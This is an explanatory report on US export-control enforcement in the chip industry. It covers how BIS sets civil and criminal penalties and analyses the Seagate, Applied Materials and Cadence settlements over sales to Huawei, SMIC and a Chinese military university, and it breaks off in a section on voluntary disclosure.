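# US export-control penalties in the chip industry: Seagate, Cadence and the settlements that followed

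## How the United States penalises export violations

The United States restricts the export of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. A company that ships a controlled item without the required licence can be fined, barred from exporting and, in serious cases, criminally prosecuted. Several of the largest penalties have been for sales to China by chip and electronics companies. The disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 2023. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 and agreed to pay $140.6 million, and Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252.5 million in 2026.

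### The agencies and the rules

BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on exporting commercial items that can also have military uses, and decides licence applications. Its investigative arm is the Office of Export Enforcement (OEE). The governing statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its penalties are in 50 U.S.C. 4819. The next section authorises the Commerce Department to subpoena records, search and seize shipments, run undercover operations and make arrests. OEE can bring civil cases itself, in BIS's name, but it cannot prosecute crimes. It refers suspected crimes to the Justice Department, where the National Security Division and the local US attorney's office handle them.

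The EAR still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. If a distributor in Singapore buys an American instrument and ships it on to Malaysia, the second shipment is a reexport. If a factory in China passes the instrument to another Chinese firm, that is an in-country transfer. Either can require a US licence, even though no American takes part. Under the foreign direct product rule (FDP rule), the EAR also cover some goods made abroad with US technology or with equipment derived from it.

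Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS assigns sensitive items a classification number on its control list. Everything else subject to the EAR is classed as EAR99, which covers most ordinary commercial goods. EAR99 items can usually be exported without a licence.

The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive items subject to the EAR without a licence. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy adds an organisation when it finds reasonable cause to believe that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. The committee listed the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019, and the licence requirement then covered "all items subject to the EAR", according to BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International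 Headquarters*. Those items include EAR99 items, so a plain cable that could go to most Chinese firms without a licence needs one if the customer is Huawei.

Export-control penalties can apply to modest goods. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a California manufacturer that sold about $400,088 worth of polyvinyl alcohol brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. Although the manufacturer sold the brushes through third-party distributors, BIS counted 18 violations and imposed a $1.7 million penalty, which it suspended.

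### Civil and criminal liability

BIS does not have to prove intent for most civil violations. An exporter that needed a licence and shipped without one is liable even if it had checked the rules and misunderstood them. When BIS revised its penalty guidance in 2016, it noted that because administrative penalties do not require wilful intent, it could bring civil cases in a much wider range of circumstances than prosecutors could bring criminal ones.

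Some provisions do depend on what the company knew. For example, a company commits a separate violation if it finances or services an item knowing that someone has exported it unlawfully. Knowledge in the EAR means actual knowledge or awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it from warning signs that a company ignored. The FDP rule as BIS applied it to Huawei also depended on knowledge, but of a fact about the deal, namely that a listed Huawei company was a party to it. A seller can know that and still wrongly believe that it needs no licence.

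The statutory maximum civil penalty is $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments have raised the fixed sum to $374,474, which has applied since January 2025, according to the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026), White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies to keep their 2025 levels because a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 price index used to calculate the adjustment. Pending legislation could raise fines further, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (September 2026).

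The maximum penalty BIS can impose for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the fixed sum applies to transactions worth less than $187,237. The number of violations can therefore matter as much as the money involved. A company that makes one unlawful sale worth $2.5 million faces a maximum penalty of $5 million. If it instead sells the same goods in fifty shipments of $50,000 each, the fixed sum applies to every shipment, and the maximum rises to fifty times $374,474, or about $18.7 million.

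A criminal conviction requires wilfulness. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) with Cadence lists the elements of the underlying offence: the defendant exported, or helped to export, an item subject to the EAR; the export required a licence; the defendant did not obtain one; and the defendant acted "knowingly and willfully". Prosecutors must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt. Wilfulness is the hard one to prove because it generally involves awareness that the act is unlawful, and an honest misreading of a complicated rule is evidence against it.

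The criminal maximum under section 4819 is a $1 million fine per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. A $1 million fine is trivial for a large company, but the total penalty can be higher. A convicted defendant also forfeits the proceeds of the violation, and prosecutors can charge conspiracy, as they did with Cadence, for which a court may impose a fine of twice the gross gain from the offence. BIS may also bar a convicted company from exporting for up to ten years.

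### How BIS sets a civil penalty

BIS has wide discretion to set a penalty between zero and the statutory maximum. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* of the EAR, which contains its guidance on settlements, explains how it uses that discretion. OEE first decides whether the case calls for a fine. It can close the matter with a no-action letter or send a warning letter. For more serious conduct that did no serious harm to national security, it can settle for training and compliance requirements without any payment.

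If a fine is appropriate, the director of OEE decides whether the case is "egregious", meaning a particularly serious violation that calls for a strong response. The director looks mainly at whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, how much its managers knew, and how much the export harmed, or could have harmed, the purposes of the controls. The director also considers the company's characteristics, such as its size and experience.

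OEE then considers whether the company made a voluntary self-disclosure, which means notifying OEE of the violation on its own initiative and in the prescribed form. For a significant violation, the company sends a short first notice as soon as possible after discovery and has 180 days to complete a full account. Minor or technical violations get a faster review, which OEE generally aims to finish within 60 days. According to the law firm Troutman, BIS has said that nearly all past disclosures ended in no-action or warning letters rather than fines.

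The ceiling on the "base penalty" depends on whether the violation was egregious and whether it was disclosed. BIS changed half of this scheme in September 2024 through its *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), so the Seagate settlement came under the older version and the Cadence and Applied Materials settlements under the newer one. The table compares the two versions and shows the current ceiling for a single sale worth $10 million.

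| Type of case | Base penalty in 2023 | Base penalty since September 2024 | Current ceiling on a $10 million sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, disclosed | Half the transaction value, at most $125,000 | Up to half the transaction value | $5 million |
| Not egregious, not disclosed | An amount from a fixed schedule, at most $250,000 | Up to the transaction value | $10 million |
| Egregious, disclosed | Up to half the statutory maximum | Unchanged | $10 million |
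| Egregious, not disclosed | Up to the statutory maximum | Unchanged | $20 million |

The old caps applied to each violation, regardless of the size of the sale. BIS gave the example of a company that disclosed a non-egregious violation involving a $100 million transaction. The base penalty could not exceed $125,000, or 0.125 per cent of the transaction's value. BIS judged that too little to deter anyone or to justify spending on compliance. The penalty in a high-value case therefore depended almost entirely on whether BIS found the violation egregious, since without that finding it was limited to sums that a large exporter would hardly notice.

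Today a finding that a case is egregious makes the most difference when the sales are small. On a $10 million sale, it doubles the maximum penalty. The California manufacturer's 18 violations averaged about $22,000 each, and for a violation of that size the finding raises the maximum roughly seventeen times, because a fixed sum of $374,474 replaces the transaction value as the limit. Without the finding, the manufacturer's base penalties could have totalled no more than $400,088. The actual penalty was more than four times that, so OEE either treated the case as egregious or raised the figure steeply on other grounds.

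OEE considers those other grounds at the last step, when it adjusts the base penalty up or down. Concealment, a pattern of violations and the involvement of senior managers raise the penalty. Prompt corrective action and exceptional cooperation lower it, as does evidence that BIS would probably have granted a licence had the company applied. That last argument is of little use to a company whose customer faces a presumption of denial. The quality of the company's compliance programme can raise or lower the penalty, and OEE may also consider how the penalty would affect other firms in the industry.

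In 2023 some of these adjustments had specified percentages, such as a reduction of up to 25 per cent for a first offence. BIS removed the percentages in 2024, saying that companies had come to treat them as entitlements that aggravating facts could not offset. It also began treating a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor in its own right, which can increase the penalty. Under the earlier guidance, a company that found a violation and did not report it lost only the credit for coming forward. BIS gave the new factor the letter D, which had belonged to "individual characteristics", but left the old label in the passage on egregious cases. It is therefore uncertain how much weight non-disclosure has in deciding whether a case is egregious.

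The 2024 text was still in force in late August 2026. BIS's web page *Penalties* describes the revision as promoting "greater transparency and predictability". Linking the ceilings to transaction value makes them easier to work out. But every base penalty is now "up to" some amount, and the adjustments have no scale, so a company can calculate its maximum penalty far more easily than its likely one.

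### From proposed charging letter to order

Most companies never contest a case before a judge. When OEE has finished investigating and the company is willing to settle, BIS prepares a proposed charging letter, which sets out the violations it is ready to charge. The two sides then negotiate a settlement agreement and a draft order. Under BIS's *Settlement* rule, these go to the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement, whose signature brings the order into effect. If the Assistant Secretary refuses to sign, the case continues as though the parties had never made a proposal.

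A company has the right to contest charges at a hearing, but the guidance gives it good reasons to settle first. In an early settlement, OEE generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction. One shipment can involve several violations. For example, an exporter that misclassifies an item may commit one violation by shipping it and two more by making false statements on the export filing. If negotiations fail, BIS can charge all three, which raises the maximum penalty on a $50,000 shipment from $374,474 to about $1.12 million. The guidance's limits on base penalties also no longer apply if the case goes to judgment.

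The order usually includes more than a fine. BIS may require staff training or audits of the company's export controls, and it may attach a suspended denial order. A denial order bars a company from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR and forbids other businesses to take part in such transactions with it. This could be far worse than a fine for a manufacturer that depends on American parts or software. A suspended ban takes effect only if the company breaks the settlement terms. Seagate's order required three audits and imposed a five-year denial order, suspended for as long as Seagate pays on time and delivers the audit reports. BIS can suspend a fine in the same way, for example when a company has limited means to pay.

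A settlement binds only BIS and the company that signed it. No judge has tested BIS's reading of the rules in such a case, and BIS tells companies that they have no right to particular terms "regardless of settlement positions OEE has taken in other cases". OEE does consider earlier outcomes when it weighs an offer, so the published settlements are useful as benchmarks. They are less useful where a company resolves civil and criminal charges together, because each authority may adjust its demand to account for the other's. The orders also may not explain how the penalty was calculated. Seagate's order lists the number of violations, the value of the sales and the penalty, but not whether OEE considered the case egregious or how it weighed the factors for and against the company.

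## Seagate and Applied Materials: civil penalties after misread rules

Seagate and Applied Materials each sold to a Chinese company on the Entity List, believing that no licence was necessary. BIS concluded that both had misread the EAR, and both accepted civil settlements. Seagate agreed to pay 27 cents for each dollar of unlawful sales, while Applied Materials agreed to pay two dollars.

### The foreign direct product rule for Huawei

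Huawei's listing in May 2019 left many foreign-made goods unrestricted because they were outside the EAR. In May 2020, BIS extended the FDP rule to some foreign-made goods that came from Huawei's own designs. Huawei could still buy goods that other companies had designed, so BIS dropped the design condition in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), which took effect on 17 August. Standard products such as hard drives could now need a licence too.

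From then on, a company selling foreign-made goods had to work through three questions:

1. Did it know that a listed Huawei company was a party to the deal, for example as buyer, consignee or end user? Knowing that the goods would go into Huawei's own products was also enough.
2. Had a factory outside the United States made the goods with equipment derived from certain US technology or software? The equipment itself could come from any country.
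3. Was that equipment essential to production?

If all three answers were yes, the sale needed a licence, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial. It would review applications case by case only for goods that could not support networks newer than 4G. Sellers could still ship goods already in production until 14 September 2020.

BIS defined "essential" very broadly. When a commenter asked what the word meant, BIS replied that equipment in the listed categories was essential if a factory used it at any stage of production, including inspection, testing and quality assurance. A single inspection machine near the start of a production line could therefore bring every finished product under US export controls.

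The rule applied to Seagate because of the equipment in its factories. In a hard drive, a tiny head reads and writes data on a spinning disk. Seagate inspected the disks with a laser system that detected pits, bumps and particles, and made the heads with machines that etch wafers and deposit thin films on them. According to BIS's order, both kinds of machine derived from US technology named in the rule. Seagate therefore needed a licence to sell the drives to Huawei, even if they contained no American parts.

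### Seagate's sales to Huawei

Seagate believed it had to assess only the last stage of its manufacturing process. That reading would presumably have excluded the machines that made the heads and inspected the disks. BIS had contradicted this reading in an answer published on 20 August 2020, almost four weeks before the first sale listed in its schedule of violations. That sale, of 120 drives, took place on 15 September, the day after the grace period ended.

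The only other makers of hard drives, Western Digital and Toshiba, stopped supplying Huawei and said they would not resume without a licence. One of them repeated this at a conference on 14 September. Seagate's chief financial officer said at the same event that the company was still finishing its assessment but did not think it needed a licence. Within days, Seagate was Huawei's only supplier of hard drives.

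Huawei's spending on Seagate drives rose from less than $400 million in 2019 to about $600 million in 2020. In December 2020 the two companies signed a three-year cooperation agreement, and a senior Seagate manager told colleagues that the company had cut a US customer's allocation to support China. Huawei ordered another two million drives in January 2021.

On 27 January 2021 the supplier of Seagate's etching and deposition machines warned the company that they derived from controlled US technology. The supplier said that using them in any essential part of production, including inspection and testing, would trigger the licence requirement for Huawei. This contradicted Seagate's reading of the rule, which considered only the last stage of production. Seagate kept shipping, and in March it signed a further agreement under which Huawei would buy at least 5.2 million drives that year.

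Seagate also financed the purchases. Between January and September 2021, it approved four temporary credit lines for Huawei, worth $1.045 billion in total. It approved the largest, for $350 million, within minutes. Huawei could not owe the full total at once, because the September line replaced the one from July. The approvals show that Seagate's US headquarters knew how large the Huawei business had become.

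The sales ended in late September 2021. By then, BIS counted 429 violations involving 7,420,496 drives worth about $1.105 billion.

Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee reported in October 2021 that Seagate had probably broken the FDP rule, although the company had told them its products needed no licence. BIS sent Seagate a proposed charging letter in August 2022. In a securities filing that October, Seagate replied that its drives were not subject to the EAR and that it believed it had complied with the law, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Tech Company Says BIS Accused It of Violating Export Controls*. Six months later it admitted the conduct and agreed not to publicly dispute BIS's allegations.

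Under the April 2023 settlement, Seagate pays $300 million in 20 quarterly instalments of $15 million, from October 2023 to July 2028. If it misses one, the whole balance can become due immediately. The settlement also requires three audits. An outside consultant had to do the first, and Seagate's own staff may do the others.

The $300 million penalty was 27 per cent of the value of the sales and less than 14 per cent of twice that value, about $2.21 billion. The statutory maximum was slightly higher than $2.21 billion, because BIS could have applied the fixed sum, then $353,534, to small shipments. For example, one of the 429 violations involved five drives worth $1,065.

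In its press release, BIS (2023) instead compared the penalty with Seagate's profit, estimating that $300 million was more than twice the company's net profit from the sales. Payment in instalments reduced the penalty's present value. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the 20 payments were worth about $264 million in mid-2023, assuming that Seagate owes no interest on instalments paid on time.

### Applied Materials and the Korean assembly route

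Applied Materials makes ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon wafers to change their electrical properties. It built the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and normally sent them straight to customers. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, was one of its biggest Chinese customers. SMIC bought 180 machines of various kinds from Applied between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, and most of them needed no licence.

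In spring 2020 Applied's trade-compliance group began preparing for possible restrictions on customers with military links. It considered a plan, which Applied called "dual-build", to move part of the work on SMIC's implanters to a South Korean subsidiary that had mainly refurbished used machines. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes what happened next.

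On 25 September 2020 BIS sent Applied an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on the company that receives it. The letter required licences for certain items going to SMIC, including ion implanters, because of the risk of military use. The next day a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. On 18 December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, which extended the licence requirement to everything subject to the EAR.

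Applied sought licences to ship from Massachusetts, but it feared losing SMIC while it waited. It estimated that the implanter business was worth $112 million to $150 million a year and that losing SMIC altogether would cost more than $1 billion a year. In January 2021 a manager warned that competitors were telling SMIC they could deliver immediately. The first machine to go through the new process left Korea that March.

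For each order from SMIC, workers in Gloucester partly built the modules. Applied then sent the unfinished modules to Korea with nearly all the parts needed to complete them. Workers there finished and tested the machines and sent them on to China. Some modules sat in storage in Korea and had no work done on them there.

Applied's legal argument depended on whether the finished machines were still American, in which case they needed a licence. A foreign-made item with American parts is usually subject to the EAR only if controlled US content makes up more than 25 per cent of it, unless the FDP rule applies. Applied's trade group gave great weight to the hours of labour in Korea and decided that the work there had "substantially transformed" the machines and so made them foreign. Applied's compliance software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block by hand when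 a shipment passed their checklist.

BIS rejected the argument because "substantial transformation" is a customs concept that appears nowhere in the EAR. Production for the SMIC order had begun in the United States, and almost all the parts had come from there, so finishing and testing the machines in Korea did not make them foreign. The 25 per cent threshold applies only to foreign-made items and was therefore irrelevant.

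BIS limited this conclusion to cases in which few or no parts reach the foreign factory from outside the United States. It did not say how many such parts would make a machine foreign, so a manufacturer that combines American modules with a substantial share of foreign components still has no clear test.

BIS charged Applied with 56 violations. Fifty-four were completed reexports between March 2021 and June 2022, worth about $118.5 million, and two were attempts worth $3.9 million each. One attempt dated from November 2020, before BIS added SMIC to the Entity List, so BIS based that charge on its September letter. Applied agreed to pay $252,500,300, exactly twice the $126,250,150 combined value of the completed and attempted shipments.

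Applied had 30 days to pay. It must also carry out two internal audits of its exports of chipmaking equipment to China, covering 2026 and 2027, and it faces a three-year suspended denial order. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer worked for the company.

In its announcement, Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a "misunderstanding" of the regulations, a word BIS also used in the order. The company reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, had closed related investigations without action.

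*BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the same facts more harshly, as evidence of "active evasion". Applied accelerated the Korean plan the day after it received the letter, which supports that view. But evasion is a separate violation under the EAR, and BIS did not charge it. The compliance group's checklist and written reasoning would also have made wilfulness hard to prove in a criminal case, which may be why prosecutors dropped the matter.

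### Why the penalty ratios differ

| | Seagate | Applied Materials |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | April 2023 | February 2026 |
| Customer | Huawei | SMIC |
| Violations | 429 | 56 |
| Value of transactions | $1.105 billion | $126.3 million |
| Penalty | $300 million | $252.5 million |
| Penalty ratio | 0.27 | 2.0 |
| Share of twice the transaction value | Under 14% | 100% |
| Payment | 20 quarterly instalments | Within 30 days |
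| Audits | Three, one of them external | Two, both internal |
| Suspended denial order | Five years | Three years |

Seagate would have owed about $2.2 billion at Applied's ratio, and Applied would have owed about $34 million at Seagate's. BIS did not explain how it reached either penalty, so any account of the gap is partly inference. The documents best support two explanations, that BIS had warned Applied directly and that a maximum penalty for Seagate would have been very large.

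The revised penalty guidance explains little of the difference between the two penalties relative to transaction value. If BIS had treated the cases as non-egregious, the base penalties could have totalled at most about $107 million for Seagate under the 2023 guidance and about $126 million for Applied under the current version. Both companies agreed to pay far more, so BIS probably treated both cases as egregious, and the ceiling for egregious cases did not change. Even with the full first-offence reduction that BIS has since abolished, Applied would have paid about $189 million, or 1.5 times the value of its transactions.

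The change of administration is harder to rule out, since Biden appointees settled with Seagate and Trump appointees settled with Applied. But the Trump appointees have not always demanded the maximum. *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026) describes a settlement from the month before Applied's, in which the German engineering company Exyte agreed to pay $1.5 million over goods worth about $2.85 million, a ratio of 0.53. The comparison is weak, however, because Exyte had disclosed its own violations.

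Coastal PVA Technology, a California brush manufacturer, is a better comparison. It explained its sales only after BIS sent it an inquiry, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks. Its suspended penalty was about a quarter of the statutory maximum of $6.7 million. But Coastal is far smaller than Applied, so this leniency does not show how the same officials would have treated Seagate.

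The clearest difference between the cases is that BIS warned Applied directly, in a letter that named the customer and the type of equipment. Applied then hurried to set up a new production route for that one customer. Seagate received no such letter before its sales and kept using its existing factories. Rerouting production after a direct warning is easier to describe as reckless, which would justify a heavier penalty.

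Still, Seagate also had warnings. Its supplier's notice addressed the point Seagate had misread, whereas BIS does not claim that its letter to Applied discussed assembly abroad. Either company could have asked BIS for a formal advisory opinion, but neither order mentions such a request.

BIS probably stopped far below the $2.2 billion maximum with Seagate because that sum was so large. The $300 million penalty was already BIS's largest standalone administrative penalty, and the maximum would have been more than seven times as much. Seagate's ability to pay may also have played a part. BIS gave the company five years to pay, which suggests that it considered Seagate's finances, but the order contains no finding that Seagate could not afford more. BIS also publicised the comparison with profit, which suggests that it wanted a penalty clearly larger than Seagate's gain and did not try to approach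 the legal limit.

Applied could afford the maximum penalty, which was about 1 per cent of its 2022 revenue of $25.8 billion. Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, told Kharon that BIS had made a point of mentioning Applied's revenue in the settlement documents. He thought the penalty reflected a view that big companies pay little attention to small fines, and also a lack of "real mitigation". In its favour, Applied had a compliance programme, had applied for more than 1,100 licences and had parted with the people responsible, but it still received the maximum penalty.

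Companies also rarely settle for the maximum that BIS could impose on the charges in the letter. Applied may have done so because BIS can add charges if a case goes to a hearing, or because of what the deal covered. BIS promised Seagate that it would bring no further civil case over the transactions detailed in its charging letter, while Applied's protection covers every transaction that BIS investigated in the case. If BIS had examined other sales without charging them, Applied may have accepted the maximum on 56 violations in return for protection on the rest. Its penalty as a share of all the sales under investigation would then be lower than the ratio of 2.0 suggests.

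## Cadence's guilty plea, and companies that came forward

In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and settled 61 civil charges with BIS. Its sales staff in China had known that their customer was a military university on the Entity List and dealt with it under another name, so Cadence could not say that it had misread the rules, as Seagate and Applied Materials could.

### Chip-design tools and the university

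Cadence sells electronic design automation (EDA), the software and hardware that engineers use to design chips. A modern processor has billions of transistors, too many to arrange or check by hand. EDA software turns a description of what a chip should do into a physical layout, and simulates the design to catch errors before a factory makes it. Simulating a large chip in software is slow, so Cadence sells and lends machines that imitate the unfinished chip at much higher speed. It also licenses design intellectual property (IP), ready-made blocks of circuitry that customers build into their own chips.

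Most Chinese companies could buy the products in this case without a licence. Some of the products were EAR99 items, and the US controlled the others only for anti-terrorism reasons. Those controls do not restrict ordinary sales to China. The sales in this case needed a licence because of who the customer was.

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. BIS put the university on the Entity List on 18 February 2015. NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers, which US officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. EDA tools raised the same concern because NUDT could use them to design its own processors when it could no longer buy American ones.

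### Sales to "Central South CAD Center"

Cadence's Chinese subsidiary, Cadence China, had sold since 2002 to a customer it recorded as Central South CAD Center (CSCC). Its customer database listed CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, Changsha. No such address exists, but 54 Deya Road is on the campus of the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), according to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*.

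On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff that sales to NUDT would now require licences. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". The following January an account executive told a NUDT professor that future projects could continue under the CSCC name or any other, and the professor chose CSCC.

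Cadence admitted these exchanges in the statement of facts attached to its plea agreement with the Justice Department. It also admitted that in March 2016 a sales director prepared slides describing NUDT as "embargoed" for a meeting that the account executive attended. In October 2019 another sales manager had a colleague recall a weekly email that mentioned the People's Liberation Army in connection with CSCC, and the colleague resent it without the reference.

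Technical staff installed Cadence hardware at NUDT, which one technician described as a "military based campus". Another explained that the site had no email or internet access because of its strict military rules.

Managers outside China also had clues. In August 2016 the vice-president for the Asia-Pacific region told a senior colleague that CSCC designed chips for the TianHe supercomputer, the project for which BIS had listed NUDT. Cadence China then sold CSCC more than $43 million of products. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that Cadence had reviewed CSCC's credit since 2011 without obtaining any financial information, and that staff could find nothing about the company in English or Chinese. A finance vice-president suggested relying on CSCC's payment history, and another $15.6 million of exports followed.

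Cadence had some safeguards. Its export control officer trained sales staff in China to report customers with military links, and in January 2019 the company asked CSCC for written assurance that no prohibited user was involved. But Cadence had only one such officer until 2019, and the assurance depended on the honesty of the customer under suspicion.

In 2020, BIS tightened a separate rule on exports to military users, which prompted Cadence's compliance staff to re-examine Chinese customers. They found no public record of CSCC, but Cadence's own files contained NUDT email addresses and evidence of hardware on the campus. Cadence stopped selling to CSCC on about 10 September 2020, more than five years after the listing.

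### The transfer to Phytium

In early October the head of CSCC wrote a complaint to a senior Cadence executive, saying that CSCC was "effectively" Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that supplied processors for the TianHe machines, and naming other American companies still selling to CSCC. The executive forwarded the complaint to colleagues. Cadence then agreed to let CSCC assign its contracts to Phytium.

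Phytium was not yet on the Entity List when Cadence vetted it. Cadence confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal entity, verified the installation addresses and obtained a written promise that nobody from a listed organisation would use the products unlawfully.

These checks did not address the main legal problem. The EAR bans dealing in items known to have been exported unlawfully, even when the new recipient is unlisted. Cadence had just dropped CSCC because of its links to NUDT, so it knew the original exports had broken the rules.

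Staff also doubted that Phytium was a new customer. One employee called Phytium and CSCC "the same customer", and the account executive named the same NUDT professor as the contact for both. A deputy general counsel who worked on the assignment wrote that the two were "related with respect to all these transactions".

Cadence transferred software and design IP between November 2020 and 1 February 2021. It also planned to transfer hardware but never did. BIS sent Cadence a subpoena that February. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium on 31 March, eight days before BIS's listing of Phytium took effect.

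### The 61 civil charges

| Charges | Conduct | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Ten sales of EDA hardware to CSCC | $21.96 million |
| 11–27 | Seventeen sales of EDA software to CSCC | $2.63 million |
| 28–34 | Seven sales or attempted sales of design IP to CSCC | $10.79 million |
| 35–56 | Twenty-two loans of hardware and related software to CSCC | $9.93 million |
| 57 | Transfer of software and design IP to Phytium | Not stated |
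| 58 | Attempted transfer of hardware to Phytium | Not stated |
| 59–61 | Software downloads by three other listed companies | Not stated |

The first 56 charges add up to $45.3 million, the figure that both agencies used to calculate penalties. More than a fifth of that was for equipment that Cadence had lent, because lending to a listed organisation requires a licence just as selling does.

The last three charges, unrelated to NUDT, concerned Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron. Gaps in Cadence's systems let them keep downloading its software after BIS had listed them. They could not use most of it because Cadence had not given them the licence keys.

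The Justice Department's figures conflict. Its press release, *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, and its case page, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), both cite at least 59 exports, while the plea agreement cites at least 56. The three download charges probably don't explain the difference of three, because those downloads went to other companies and continued into 2021. The lower figure is safer because Cadence formally admitted it and it matches BIS's charges.

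### From "reason to know" to wilfulness

For the sales and loans to CSCC, BIS charged that Cadence China had "reason to know" that CSCC was NUDT. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes this standard, so BIS could rely on ignored warning signs. The campus address, the NUDT email accounts and the technicians' visits were enough, whether or not any particular employee had inferred from them that CSCC was NUDT. BIS did not allege knowledge for the downloads.

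The criminal charge required prosecutors to prove wilfulness. The officer's email on the day of the listing and the "embargoed" slides showed that staff knew about the restriction. The instruction about names and the edited weekly email showed that staff were hiding the connection. By contrast, Applied Materials, which was not prosecuted, had left a written record of why its staff thought the shipments were legal.

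Cadence itself pleaded guilty, although most of the conduct took place at its subsidiary, as Paul, Weiss' *US software and semiconductor company resolves criminal and civil export control enforcement* points out. Under US law, a company can be criminally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, even if they hide it from their superiors. A parent company is not automatically liable for what a subsidiary does, but Cadence admitted that it wholly controlled Cadence China, that the subsidiary had acted on its behalf, and that it was responsible for its employees and agents.

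The sales staff had kept the truth from Cadence's compliance department, so for the sales to CSCC, the parent was largely answering for what people in China knew. The case against the parent was more direct for the Phytium transfer, which Cadence approved after its US legal team had discovered the link to NUDT. The plea agreement protects the company and its subsidiaries, but not any individual, from further charges over this conduct.

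### How the penalties came to $140.6 million

The two agencies announced penalties of about $118 million and $95 million, but Cadence paid far less than the total because each agency credited money paid to the other.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gross gain from the offence | $45,305,317 |
| Maximum criminal fine, twice the gain | $90,610,635 |
| Criminal fine after a 20 per cent reduction | $72,488,508 |
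| Forfeiture | $45,305,317 |
| BIS civil penalty | $95,312,000 |
| Fine, forfeiture and civil penalty before credits | $213,105,825 |
| Justice Department credit for payment to BIS | −$24,832,508 |
| BIS credit for payment to the Justice Department | −$47,656,000 |
| Net payment | $140,617,317 |

Under BIS's order, Cadence had to pay the agency $47,656,000, half of the civil penalty, within 30 days. BIS suspended the other half until Cadence paid the criminal penalty, and then counted that half as paid. If Cadence had failed to pay the Justice Department, the suspended half would have become due immediately.

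The two credits add up to $72,488,508, the whole criminal fine. Cadence therefore paid the same total as it would have with only the civil penalty and the forfeiture, though the fine determined which agency received the money.

Cadence's net payment was 3.1 times the value of the exports. Without the forfeiture, the ratio falls to 2.1, close to the 2.0 for Applied Materials, whose case was purely civil. The criminal case therefore increased what Cadence paid mainly through the forfeiture, which equaled the full value of the exports, with no deduction for Cadence's costs.

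BIS's penalty was also slightly more than twice the value of the 56 exports, so BIS reduced the penalty for those charges little, if at all. It is unclear how close the penalty came to the maximum for all 61 charges, because the order doesn't list a value for the Phytium transfers.

### Cooperation, probation and the sentence

Cadence received no credit for voluntary self-disclosure because it had not reported the sales to prosecutors in time. It received some credit for cooperation because it gave detailed presentations, arranged interviews, brought one foreign-based employee to the United States for questioning, and picked out important documents for investigators, including ones that harmed its own case.

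Prosecutors withheld full credit because Cadence had not, on its own initiative, obtained certain employee communications or arranged interviews with relevant staff in China. Chinese law restricts companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement. This may have been an obstacle, but the plea agreement does not give it as a reason.

The resulting 20 per cent reduction, which also reflected compliance improvements, took $18.1 million off the criminal fine. Because of the credits, it is much less clear that Cadence's total bill fell by that amount. The total would have fallen only if the agencies would have demanded more overall had the fine been higher.

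The agreed sentence includes three years of probation, during which Cadence must report to prosecutors every year on its compliance programme. Prosecutors decided it did not need an independent monitor. BIS required two internal audits, covering the years beginning in September 2025 and September 2026, with reports due in March 2027 and March 2028. BIS imposed suspended denial orders on Seagate and Applied Materials but not on Cadence, though it made compliance with the settlement a condition of Cadence's export privileges.

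The plea agreement needed a judge's approval, and either side could withdraw if the judge rejected the agreed terms. The two sides asked the court to accept the plea and impose the sentence on the same day. The Justice Department's case page, last updated on 12 September 2025, does not record a sentence. Cadence said in its annual report, *CDNS FY 2025 Form 10 K*, that it had paid the $140.6 million by the end of September 2025. The payment does not show that the court had sentenced the company, because the plea agreement required it to pay within ten business days of signing. The annual report refers to "our probation", which suggests that the sentence had taken effect, but its account of the settlement gives no sentencing date.

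### What disclosure appears to save

Cadence discovered the link to NUDT about five months before it received BIS's subpoena. If it had disclosed the sales in that time, BIS's guidance would have halved the maximum base penalty for an egregious case, from about $90.6 million to $45.3 million for the 56 exports.

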